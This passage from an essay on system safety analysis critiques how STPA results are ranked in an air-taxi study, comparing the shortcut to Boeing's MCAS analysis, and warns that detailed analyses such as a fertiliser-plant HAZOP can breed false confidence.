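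Severity scores came from workshops with the British aviation regulator, an air traffic service, an air-taxi company and a company that runs landing sites. The participants ranked 20 possible losses. The death of everyone involved scores 20, the complete loss of an aircraft 17, a complete loss of customer satisfaction 16, and minor injuries 10. An unsafe control action gets the score of the worst loss it could cause. If an aerodrome keeps an air taxi waiting in the air with its battery almost empty, the aircraft could fall, so that action scores 20. The scale mixes safety with commercial interests, and a passenger might disagree with ranking customer satisfaction above minor injuries.

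Experts then score each action on several factors. Elizebeth and colleagues list five, including the likelihood that the action will occur. The analysis therefore uses probability again, this time as estimated by experts. This may be reasonable for a new kind of aircraft with no operating history, but it does not answer Leveson's objection, because the experts have no more data on undiscovered design errors than anybody else.

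El Badaoui and colleagues try to make the ranking more objective with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. If an action stays near the top when the experts' scores change, its position does not depend on one person's opinion. The simulation accounts for disagreement between experts but cannot correct a mistake they all share. Boeing and the FAA shared such a mistake about pilots, and small random changes to scores based on it would probably not have changed MCAS's place in the ranking.

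The order of the steps creates a further risk. The team ranked the unsafe control actions before working out how each could happen, and took only the top 110 on to that stage. Boeing had cut its analysis of MCAS short in much the same way because it rated the hazard "major". Elizebeth and colleagues say the ranking is meant to set the order of the work, not to leave anything out. That requires somebody to return to the other 207 actions, which a team short of time may never do. A simple safeguard would be to analyse a random sample of the low-ranked actions in full and check whether any should have ranked higher.

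Nobody yet knows whether the ranking picked the right 110. El Badaoui and colleagues acknowledge that there is no scientifically definitive way to prioritise STPA results. Researchers could test the method on an older system whose accidents are known, using experts unaware of them, as at the fertiliser plant.

### When an analysis passes for proof

A long and careful analysis can also make people too confident. Kroll and colleagues favour STAMP and want researchers to try it on systems that use artificial intelligence, but they warn that a STAMP model represents only part of a system and that an analysis is valid only within the limits the analyst has set. More detail within those limits makes people more likely to assume that a system that passes the analysis is safe.

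The HAZOP at the fertiliser plant shows how this could happen. A manager who saw 436 actions from a well-qualified team, with independent reviews, had good reason to think the plant was safe. The 432 requirements from the air-taxi study could have the same effect on a regulator. Neither number indicates how much the analysts missed.

An accident after launch proves that a system was unsafe, but as Kroll and colleagues point out, a period without problems does not prove that it is safe. The track circuit at Rosslyn, for example, had been faulty for years before the near-collisions there.

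As one remedy, Kroll and colleagues recommend giving someone the job of arguing against the analysis. They caution that in team experiments, an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues saw the dissent as a formality. The critic needs independence, access to the facts, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. In an STPA, the critic could start by checking the boundary of the control structure for controllers the analysts left out.
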